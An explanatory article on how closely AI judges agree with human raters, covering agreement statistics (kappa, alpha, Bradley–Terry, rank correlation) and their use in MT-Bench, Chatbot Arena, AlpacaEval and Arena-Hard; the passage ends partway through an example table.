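# How closely AI judges match human preferences: measuring it, ranking judges by it, and checking the rankings

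## AI judges, human raters and the measures of agreement between them

An AI judge is a model that rates answers or picks the better of two, usually in place of a person. Companies that build language models use AI judges to compare successive versions of a product and to rank rival models. Many also use the verdicts in training. These uses work only to the extent that the judge's verdicts resemble the ones people would have given. A judge's fidelity is how closely its verdicts match people's, and a fidelity ranking lists judges from highest fidelity to lowest.

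Cost and speed are the main reasons for replacing human raters with AI judges. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes expert assessment as the most comprehensive method available, but expensive, hard to scale and sometimes inconsistent. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words a text shares with a reference text. They are fast but miss most of what makes a story or a set of instructions good.

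*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had eleven language models mark the answers that nine models gave to 400 trivia questions. The main run took about 30 hours of GPU time, $8 of credits for a commercial model and ten hours of human marking. Adding another judge needs only computing time, while adding another model to be marked needs more human work. Careful human labelling takes much more work. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,982 ratings, three for each of 1,994 answers, after putting its annotators through a pilot of 350 tasks with a required accuracy of 80%.

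### Prompted models and reward models

Most AI judges are general-purpose language models prompted with the material to assess and instructions for assessing it. The model outputs a verdict, which can be a score (from 1 to 10, for example), a yes or no, or a choice among options. Changing the criteria means rewriting the prompt but doesn't require retraining the model.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one request and two answers, and returns a verdict of first, second or tie. Gu and colleagues list variants in which some judges must pick a winner, some may also declare a tie, and some must also say whether tied answers are both good or both bad. They also cite evidence that language models match people better when comparing two answers than when scoring one at a time.

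A reward model is a judge trained on pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person preferred. It gives each answer a single number, and training adjusts the model so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. A typical reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the two answers cannot affect the result, and exact ties almost never occur. Its criteria are fixed by the people whose choices it learned from.

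### Fidelity to whom, on what, and in answer to which question

How closely an AI judge matches human preferences depends on which people it is compared with, which items they judge and what question both answer. Han and colleagues drew their annotators from professionals in North America with at least a bachelor's degree and native-level English. A judge that matches this group may match teenagers in Jakarta less well, and no one could tell from the data. The choice of items matters as much. When one answer is plainly better, nearly any judge will agree with nearly any person, so a test set full of such pairs produces high agreement figures for every judge.

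The instructions given to markers can also decide a verdict. Thakur and colleagues told their human markers to reject underspecified answers, such as "December" where the reference was "December 20". If they had asked for leniency, the human labels would have changed, and so would the measured fidelity of every judge, even though the judges themselves were the same.

Matching people's preferences also differs from being correct. Suppose one answer explains a tax rule clearly but wrongly, and another explains it clumsily but correctly. Raters who do not know the rule may well prefer the first. A judge that spots the error then disagrees with the raters, which lowers its score on a measure of fidelity. In both *Judging the Judges* and *Judge's Verdict*, people and models assess correctness by comparing an answer with a reference answer. People can come close to unanimity on such tasks. Thakur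 and colleagues found that individual markers agreed with the majority of three on 98.5% of answers. There is no reference answer for which of two poems is better, and people disagree about that far more often. The measures below work for either kind of task, but the same value means something different in each.

### The agreement rate and what chance contributes

The agreement rate is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict:

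agreement rate = matching verdicts / all items

If a judge and a person pick the same answer in 80 of 100 pairs, their agreement rate is 80%. With 100 pairs, sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about 8 points either way, which is often more than the gap between neighbouring judges in a ranking. The 2023 MT-Bench study reported agreement of roughly 80%, which became the field's most familiar figure.

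A high rate can also come from a judge that does nothing useful. Suppose people choose the first answer in 90 of 100 pairs, and a judge replies "first" every time. It agrees with them 90% of the time without having read a word. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the agreement rate, and c is the agreement rate expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. To get c, one multiplies the two raters' frequencies for each label and adds up the products. People pick "first" 90% of the time and the judge picks it 100% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. For "second" the product is 0.1 × 0 = 0. So c is 0.9, the same as p, and kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

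When labels are balanced, the formula becomes very simple. If there are two labels and either rater uses them equally often, c is 0.5 whatever the other rater does, and

κ = (p − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p − 1

When two labels are split evenly, an agreement rate of 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.60, and 90% to 0.80. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, show how much kappa depends on that balance. In both of their examples, two people label 100 items and agree on 90. Kappa is 0.80 when the labels are split evenly, but about −0.05 when each person gives one label to 95 items and the other to 5. Di Eugenio and Glass find this awkward, since one would like to say that both pairs agree substantially. They recommend publishing 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate, next to kappa so readers can see how much the imbalance matters.

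In pairwise comparisons an experimenter can remove the imbalance by putting the answers in random order. The human labels "first" and "second" then come out nearly even, the judge that always replies "first" drops to about 50% agreement, and kappa adds no information beyond the agreement rate. But kappa corrects only for the chance agreement that shows up in the labels used. If model A's answers beat model B's in 90 of 100 pairs, the rule "always choose A" agrees with people 90% of the time, and with random positions its kappa is 0.80. If the verdicts are labeled "A" and "B" instead of "first" and "second", the same rule has a kappa of 0.

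There is no such easy remedy when judges mark answers as right or wrong, because the proportion of right answers depends on the models that produced them. Thakur and colleagues found that one judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its score was only 0.59 after correction for chance. Gemma 2B, a small language model, agreed with people more often than a simple test for an exact text match did, but it had the lowest chance-corrected score of all, so the two measures rank these two judges in opposite orders.

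The corrected figures in that study are values of Scott's pi, which has the same formula as kappa but takes c from the pooled label frequencies of both raters. At a fixed agreement rate, kappa can rise as the two raters' label frequencies diverge, because such raters would agree less often by chance. Thakur and colleagues dropped kappa because this benefits a judge that is consistently too lenient. The difference between the two measures is usually small. In an example from Di Eugenio and Glass, two people agree on 125 of 150 items, and kappa is 0.672 while pi is 0.663.

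### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form needs two raters who have both labelled every item. Human preference data seldom look like that: one pair of answers may have five votes and the next only two, from different people. Krippendorff's alpha covers such cases. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example with two raters, ten items and the labels 0 and 1. The raters disagree on four items, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they gave twenty labels, fourteen 0s and six 1s. If one draws two of these twenty labels at random, they differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, about 0.095. Agreement of 60% turns out to be barely better than luck. (Cohen's kappa for the same data is 0.091.)

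Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. In pairwise comparison, a judge that picks "tie" where a person picks "first" has made a smaller error than one that picks "second", so an analyst can give that disagreement less weight. For one set of ratings by four people, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when any two different labels count as equally far apart, 0.815 when the labels count as ranks, and 0.849 when they count as points on an evenly spaced scale.

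There is no agreed threshold for a good enough kappa or alpha. Di Eugenio and Glass describe a convention, taken from Krippendorff's earlier work, that discards results under 0.67 and allows firm conclusions only at 0.8 or above. Han and colleagues use another well-known scale, which calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". A judge's kappa of 0.65 would be discarded under the first convention but count as substantial agreement under the second. It is more informative to compare the judge with a human baseline, meaning how well one person matches other people on the same items. Han and colleagues' annotators matched one another with an average kappa of 0.801, so a judge that reaches 0.79 against them agrees with them about as closely as they agree with each other.

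### Bradley–Terry scores

Agreement measures compare two sets of verdicts. To turn verdicts into a ranking of models, most leaderboards of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves for sports and chess. It gives each competitor a positive strength s and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The strengths of A and B are then in the ratio 3 to 1, and those of B and C in the ratio 3 to 2, so we can give the three models strengths of 9, 3 and 2. The predicted chance that A beats C is 9/11, or about 82%, even though nobody has compared them. This is useful when there are hundreds of models and most pairs have never been compared.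 However, the method assumes that one number per model is enough. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

Leaderboards generally convert strengths into points on a logarithmic scale. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess, a lead of d points means

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 10-point lead has about a 51.4% chance of winning, which rises to about 64% at 100 points and 91% at 400. In the example above, A leads B by 191 points and B leads C by 70. Small gaps mean very little in practice, and it would take nearly 5,000 direct votes between two models to tell a 51.4% win rate from an even one with reasonable confidence.

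Reward models, which score one answer at a time, commonly learn through the same formula. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. On the natural logarithmic scale that reward models use, a difference of 1 means a probability of about 73%. A reward model is well calibrated if such probabilities match actual votes, so that people prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 73% of the pairs whose scores differ by 1. A model can pick the answer people prefer in most pairs and still be badly calibrated.

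### Rank correlation: Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Once people's votes have produced one ranking of models and a judge's verdicts another, a rank correlation measures how similar they are. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed lists to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau compares the lists pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Five models form ten pairs. Suppose people rank them A, B, C, D, E and the judge ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The judge reverses A and B, and also D and E. The other eight pairs match, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. With so few models the scale is coarse, because each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2.

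Spearman's rho works from the distance that each model has moved. With n models, and d the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the example, four models have each moved by one place, so the squares sum to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Tau for the same two lists is 0.6, so one paper's tau should never be compared with another paper's rho as if they were the same quantity. Rho squares the distances, so it falls faster when a single model moves a long way. If the judge puts E first and leaves the rest in order, tau is 0.2 and rho is 0. For the order C, B, A, E, D, tau is also 0.2, but rho is 0.5.

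Neither coefficient accounts for how far apart the models are in strength. Swapping two neighbours lowers the coefficient equally whether they are 10 Bradley–Terry points apart, a gap that may be pure noise in the human votes, or 100 points apart.

Correlation, including the ordinary correlation between scores, is also unaffected by constant errors. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

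### Verdict level and system level

One can therefore compare a judge with people at the verdict level, item by item, or at the system level, using the rankings of models that the verdicts produce. The two comparisons can give sharply different results. In the invented votes below, people and two AI judges compare three models, with ten requests for each pair of models and no ties.

| Pairing | People's votes | Judge X's votes | X matches people on | Judge Y's votes | Y matches people on |
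|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6–4 | 6–4 | 4 of 10 | 4–6 | 8 of 10 |
| B against C | 7–3 | 7–3 | 6 of 10 | 8–2 | 9 of 10 |
| A against C | 7–3 | 7–3 | 6 of 10 | 7–3 | 10 of 10 |
| Total wins for A, B, C | 13, 11, 6 | 13, 11, 6 | 16 of 30 | 11, 14, 5 | 27 of 30 |

Judge X agrees with people on 53% of requests. Random verdicts with the same totals would agree on about 56%, so X has no skill in telling which answer people will prefer. It still ranks the models exactly as people do, with a tau of 1, because its errors in favour of each model cancel out. Judge Y agrees with people on 90% of requests, but its three disagreements all favour B, which puts B ahead of A and lowers tau to 0.33. Y is therefore the better judge for choosing between answers to a given request, though X would have been better for a leaderboard of these three models.

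Thakur and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. One of their baselines, "contains", is a simple string match that accepts an answer if the text of a reference answer appears in it. Its Scott's pi against human markers was only 0.64, and it scored each of the nine models between 10 and 22 points lower than people did. But the shortfall was roughly similar across models, and it put only one of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. Its average rho on random subsets of six models was 0.99. The language model Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66 and a rho of 0.98, while Llama-3 70B, which agreed most closely with people on individual verdicts, had a pi of 0.88 and a rho of 0.93. The differences in rho are too small to prove that the cruder judges rank better, but the results show that a judge with mediocre verdict-level agreement can still rank models very well.

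It is less clear how far this carries over. The nine models scored from 56% to 91.5% correct when marked by humans, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Even the human ranking is unreliable where scores are close, and three of the nine models were separated by steps of half a point, or two questions out of 400. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the task was to recognise correct answers to trivia questions, on which people rarely disagree.

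### Ties, panels and answer order

After choosing a measure and a level, researchers still have to settle several details, each of which can change the result by ten points or more.

The agreement rate depends on how the researcher treats ties. Suppose people vote on 100 pairs and declare 20 of them ties, while the judge always picks a winner and matches people on 68 of the other 80. If the researcher drops the ties, agreement is 68 out of 80, or 85%. If ties count as misses, it is 68%, and if each tie earns half credit, it is 78%. The agreement expected by chance also changes, because random guessing succeeds half the time with two equally likely verdicts and a third of the time with three.

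The human label can be one person's vote or the majority vote of a panel. Suppose one answer in every pair is more popular, and each person independently picks it with a probability of 0.8. A judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a single voter 80% of the time, and no judge could do better. The same judge agrees with the majority of three voters about 90% of the time, because the majority picks the popular answer more often than a single voter does. Two people agree with each other on only 68% of pairs, so 80% agreement with single votes is well above the human baseline.

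Comparing a person with a majority that includes that person's own vote inflates the baseline, raising agreement from 68% to 84%. Thakur and colleagues compared each of their three markers with the majority of all three, which does little harm when the markers are nearly unanimous, and afterwards relied on one marker per answer. Han and colleagues correlate a judge's scores with the average of three annotators' scores, but compute kappa against each annotator separately and then take the mean.

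Lastly, many judges favour an answer because of its position, which is known as position bias, so researchers often show each pair in both orders. They then have to decide how to score the pairs where the verdict flips. Suppose people picked a winner in each of 100 pairs, and a judge keeps its verdict on 70 of them and matches people on 60 of those. On each of the other 30 pairs, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the human choice. Averaging over both orders gives 75% agreement, which is also what a single random order would give on average. Leaving out the flipped pairs raises the figure to 86%, and counting them as ties that fail to match lowers it to 60%. Han and colleagues average the two orders by having their judge assess each answer twice, with the answer and the reference in swapped positions, and taking the mean of the two scores.

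## MT-Bench: the origin of the 80 percent agreement figure

The claim that AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time comes from an experiment by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could stand in for human raters when comparing chatbots. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but researchers still use the experiment's human votes and quote its percentages.

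### Questions, models and votes

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, the base model LLaMA-13B, and two models made by training LLaMA further, Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B (Zheng and colleagues' own model). They form 15 pairs, which gives 1,200 comparisons for the opening questions and 1,200 for the follow-ups. The models were very unequal; in coding, GPT-4 won 56% of its comparisons and LLaMA-13B won 2%.

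The human raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, who earned $20 for judging 20 questions. They saw two answers from unnamed models and voted for one or for a tie, although the instructions asked them to use ties sparingly. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, they could look at a reference solution. This produced about 3,000 votes. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) re-analysed them and found between zero and five votes per comparison. Only 761 of the 2,400 comparisons had two or more votes, so agreement between people can be measured only on those.

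GPT-4 judged answers in two ways. In pairwise mode, it saw each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. In single-answer mode, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score won.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the voting website displayed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It could equally show that people are swayed by a fluent argument, since nobody read a similar argument for the opposite verdict. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the changed votes entered their data. If they did, the agreement between GPT-4 and people is higher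 than it would be for independent verdicts.

### With and without ties

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that two raters, either GPT-4 and a random person or two different people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it once with all three verdicts and once using only the comparisons in which both raters picked a winner. The number of comparisons is in brackets.

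| Raters compared | Opening question, with ties | Opening question, without ties | Follow-up, with ties | Follow-up, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) |
| GPT-4 (single scores) and a person | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) | 59% (1,285) | 84% (776) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

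The MT-Bench paper's abstract reports "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". These commonly quoted figures exclude ties. With ties included, GPT-4 and a person agreed on about two thirds of comparisons.

Part of the difference is chance, because random verdicts match more often when only two are possible. The rest arises because leaving out ties removes the comparisons with the worst agreement. On the opening questions, 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person (36%) included at least one tie, and the published percentages imply that the two agreed on only about a third of those 484. Two people did no better, both voting for a tie in little more than a quarter of the cases where at least one of them did. Raters who see a clear winner mostly pick the same one, but they seldom agree on which pairs are too close to call.

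The 85% figure also hides how often GPT-4's verdict depends on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, its verdict stayed the same in both orders only 65% of the time. The main experiment counted such reversals as ties, so the 85% excludes them. If you need a verdict on every pair, you should expect less than 85% agreement from this judge. The 85% is closer to what you want if you only care about pairs with a clear winner.

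Zheng and colleagues note that 85% is higher than the 81% agreement between people, and conclude that GPT-4 closely follows the majority. The evidence for this is weak. With 479 comparisons, sampling error alone makes the 81% uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same people and answers recur. The two percentages also cover different comparisons. GPT-4's figure excludes every pair on which its verdict changed when the answers were swapped, while the human figure includes only pairs that at least two people judged.

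Haldar and Hockenmaier even got the opposite order from the same votes. With ties included, people agreed with the majority of the human votes 82.7% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 67.1% of the time. However, a person has an advantage if that majority includes their own vote. Zheng and colleagues also compared people with the majority and got 81% and 83% on the two turns. These figures are different from the 81% without ties, which measures agreement between two people. People also came out ahead on Krippendorff's alpha, which compares raters with each other directly, with 0.478 between people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people.

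### The highest agreement a judge could reach

When a judge disagrees with a person, the judge may have picked the worse answer, or the person may have an unusual preference. A disagreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases. But the agreement between people limits how well any judge could do.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so agreement between people is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although machine learning researchers commonly assume it can't. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed with simulations that a model can exceed the agreement between annotators even when they are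 noisy and apply different standards.

The maximum follows from a short calculation. Leave ties aside, and suppose that a share 1/2 + d of people prefer the more popular answer in a given pair. If people split evenly, d is 0, and if they are unanimous, d is 1/2. Two random people agree when both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one:

(1/2 + d)² + (1/2 − d)² = 1/2 + 2d²

The best a judge can do is to pick the popular answer every time. It then matches a random person's vote with probability 1/2 + d. For a whole test set, both quantities are averages over the pairs:

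agreement between people = 1/2 + 2 × (average of d²)

ceiling for any judge = 1/2 + (average of d)

If people agree with each other 81% of the time, the average of d² is 0.31 / 2, or 0.155. The average of d can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone, because it also depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

Suppose first that votes split in the same proportion on every pair. Then d is always the square root of 0.155, or about 0.394. The popular answer gets 89.4% of the votes on every pair, which is also the ceiling.

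Now suppose that people are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. For a unanimous pair d² is 1/4, so 62% of the pairs must be unanimous for d² to average 0.155. The average of d is then 0.62 × 1/2, or 0.31, and the ceiling is 81%. A judge can't do better, because on the remaining 38% of pairs every verdict matches half of the voters.

| How people's votes split | Agreement between two people | Ceiling for a judge |
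|---|---|---|
| 89–11 on every pair | 81% | 89% |
| Unanimous on 40% of pairs, about 80–20 on the rest | 81% | 88% |
| Unanimous on 62% of pairs, 50–50 on the rest | 81% | 81% |

No other pattern of votes can put the ceiling outside this range. Since d is at most 1/2, d² is at most d/2, so the ceiling is never below the agreement between people. For a fixed average of d², the average of d is largest when all values of d are equal.

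Zheng and colleagues estimated their own upper bound by comparing individual people with the human majority. Excluding ties, they got 90% on the opening questions, slightly above the calculated maximum of 89.4%. Their figure is higher because each person's vote also counts towards the majority. When only two people voted and they disagreed, each vote counts as half a match, so 81% agreement becomes 81 + 19/2, or 90.5%. Finding the real upper bound would take many votes on each pair of answers, and MT-Bench has at most five.

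The same disagreement rate can therefore describe very different judges. Suppose a judge disagrees with single votes on 19% of pairs. If people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, this judge makes no mistakes, and all of its disagreements come from the evenly split pairs. If every pair splits 89–11, about 11 of the 19 percentage points are unavoidable, and the other 8 arise because the judge picks the less popular answer on roughly one pair in nine.

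GPT-4's 85% lies between the two ceilings, so taken at face value it rules out the pattern of unanimous and evenly split pairs. Sampling error and the different sets of comparisons make that conclusion shaky. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 newer judges on MT-Bench, and the best matched people on 85.1% of the comparisons without human ties. This would fit a ceiling only a little above 85%, but also judges that share the same mistakes.

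### What "as often as people do" allows one to conclude

If a judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, it can replace one randomly chosen rater on these pairs without lowering the average agreement. This helps anyone who would otherwise have collected a single vote per pair, but it doesn't make the judge as good as a panel. If people split 89–11 on every pair, the majority of three people matches a fourth person about 87% of the time, compared with 81% for a single person. Asking the same judge three times doesn't improve agreement in this way if it makes the same mistake each time.

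Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, argue that this is typical: human errors tend to be random, while model errors tend to be systematic. Two raters can have the same agreement rate but err on entirely different pairs. In the example above, each person picks the less popular answer on about 11 of 100 pairs, and those pairs differ from person to person. A judge with the same rate might make all 11 of those choices on mathematics questions.

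Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. When they gave it a reference solution, it failed in 3 of the 20. Some of the problems were elementary ones that GPT-4 solved when asked separately. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, although Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish self-preference.

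An average can also hide a difference between easy and contested pairs. In several datasets, including MT-Bench, Elangovan and colleagues found that AI judges seem to match or beat human agreement where people's labels are uncertain, but fall well behind it where people agree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that a person put in the judge's place can show a lead of similar size on contested items, so the judge's apparent lead there doesn't prove skill.

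The 80% figure also depends on which models were compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. With six closely matched models, Zheng and colleagues would probably have reported a much lower figure for the same judge. Comparing two successive versions of a chatbot is harder for the same reason, because they are usually close in strength.

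The choice of raters can also change the result. Zheng and colleagues voted on some of the pairs themselves, and on the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time and with the recruited raters 85% of the time. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a much starker difference when a language model scored 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already scored. Averaged over four criteria, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, because each one's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model did. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts could see each other's first scores before rating again, so the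 gap may be partly due to procedure.

### The figures as a borrowed reference point

Later papers still use the MT-Bench percentages as a general measure of how well people agree. Han, Cho and Bak (*MindTailor*, 2026) built a system that writes supportive replies to Reddit users in distress, and used three AI judges to compare its replies with those of other systems. They checked the judges against five evaluators with graduate training in psychology, and took MT-Bench's 63% with ties and 81% without ties as the human reference. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the evaluators on 64% of comparisons with ties and 74% without, when the human preferences came from average ratings. Han, Cho and Bak conclude that the first figure matches the human reference and the second is slightly below it.

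The match at 64% means little because the judges in that study declared a tie in fewer than 1% of comparisons. They were in effect choosing between two verdicts, whereas the 63% comes from raters who regularly used three. The agreement among the five evaluators, who had scored the same replies to 100 posts, would have been a better human baseline.

The choice of human agreement figure can reverse the conclusion about a judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, reports that its judge agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. For human agreement, it cites 64.7% from a different paper on related judgments. The judge looks better than a person compared with that figure, but clearly worse compared with the 81% from MT-Bench. With 32 comparisons, the judge's figure is uncertain by about 16 points either way, a range that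 includes both human figures.

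## Chatbot Arena: a public ranking used to check automatic judges

MT-Bench compares a judge with people one verdict at a time. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in the same year, 2023, made it possible to compare how they rank whole models. Its visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and the votes are combined into a public ranking. Developers of automatic tests soon began comparing their own rankings with this human one. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site. It later became a company called LMArena, which was renamed Arena in January 2026.

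### From anonymous votes to a ranking

A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names are visible don't count towards the ranking.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives every model a score on the 400-point scale. New and leading models appear in more comparisons, so the calculation reweights the votes to compensate. The site's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the list. LMArena's public ranking code also computes a 95% confidence interval for each score.

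Since November 2025, Arena has turned these intervals into a "rank spread", the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

More votes narrow the spread. In a recent Arena list, two models both score 1,485. One has 43,925 votes, an interval of ±4 points and a spread from 13th to 34th. The other has 3,995 votes, an interval of ±10 points and a spread from 9th to 50th.

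Arena (2026) reported that its text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. With that gap, the leader should beat the tenth-placed model in about 54% of votes. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors for the whole platform, which also covers images, video and code.

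### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

A developer who wants to compare ten versions of a model can't wait for thousands of votes on each. An automatic test gives an answer within hours, but the developer needs some reason to trust it. Developers usually check the test by running it on models that Arena has already ranked. If the judge's ranking resembles Arena's, they call the test faithful to human preferences. AlpacaEval (2023) and Arena-Hard (2024) made this check routine.

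AlpacaEval has about 800 requests. GPT-4-Turbo judges each model's answers against a fixed set of answers, which GPT-4-Turbo also wrote, and the win rate against this baseline determines the model's rank. The judge tended to favour long answers, so a model could climb the list by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression:

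log-odds that the model beats the baseline = model effect + length effect + request effect

The length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set this effect to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. The correction also removes any advantage that longer answers gain by containing more useful material.

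Dubois and colleagues reported that Spearman's rho with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found a larger rise, from 0.81 to 0.95, on a different list of 20 models. Kendall's tau rose from 0.63 to 0.82, which means the correction cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 35 to 17, out of 190. However, they used a version of Arena's ranking that was also corrected for length, so some of the improvement may come from treating the judge's verdicts in the same way as the human votes.

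### Arena-Hard: agreement and separability

Arena-Hard's requests come from Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how the group sorted 200,000 requests into more than 4,000 topics. Language models then counted how many of seven criteria each request met, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. LMSYS kept 250 topics whose requests met an average of at least six criteria, and drew two requests from each. These 500 requests are mostly technical problems, but LMSYS compared Arena-Hard's results with Arena's ranking for English requests of all kinds.

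GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It judged every pair in both orders, choosing one of five verdicts from much better to much worse. Testing one model cost about $25.

LMSYS doubted that rank correlation was a good way to check such a test, since it ignores the uncertainty in both rankings, and proposed two other measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Agreement covers only the pairs that Arena can separate with confidence. A test scores 1 for each of these pairs that it puts in the same order as Arena with confidence, −1 for each pair it reverses with confidence, and 0 for each pair it can't separate. Agreement is the average of these scores, so it differs from the agreement rate between individual verdicts.

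LMSYS also used each test to estimate the probability that one model ranks above another on Arena. It scored these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. The results below are for 20 models.

| Measure | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval with length correction | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho with Arena | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.941 |
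| Agreement with Arena | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

MT-Bench looks nearly as good as the others on rho but far worse on agreement because it was less precise. Arena separated about 163 of the 190 pairs and MT-Bench only about 43, so MT-Bench's agreement couldn't have exceeded roughly 26% even with all 43 in the right order. It almost reached that maximum, so it was rarely confident about a wrong order. MT-Bench beat AlpacaEval on the Brier score, which rewards uncertain predictions when there is little evidence. Which test is more faithful therefore depends on whether the user wants a decision on every pair or a probability that reflects the evidence.

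Both tests are now out of date. In November 2026, AlpacaEval's baseline model was 284th in Arena's text ranking and Arena-Hard's, GPT-4-0314, was 307th. A judge that matched Arena's voters perfectly would give the current leader a win rate of about 80% against GPT-4-0314 and the tenth-placed model about 77%, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart. Arena's successor to these tests is AutoEval, which ranks models with reward models based on its users' votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists it as live since 30 July 2026. The shortcut of checking judges against Arena's ranking is still in use, and JuStRank, for instance, applies it to a large set of judges.

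### How a crude judge can earn a high correlation

A rank correlation depends on which models are ranked as well as on the judge. In the invented example below, a crude judge is off by 5 to 25 points on each of five models. Its errors are the same in both halves of the table, but the models are 10 points apart on the left and 100 points apart on the right.

| Model | Close models: people's score | Close models: judge's score | Unequal models: people's score | Unequal models: judge's score |
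|---|---|---|---|---|
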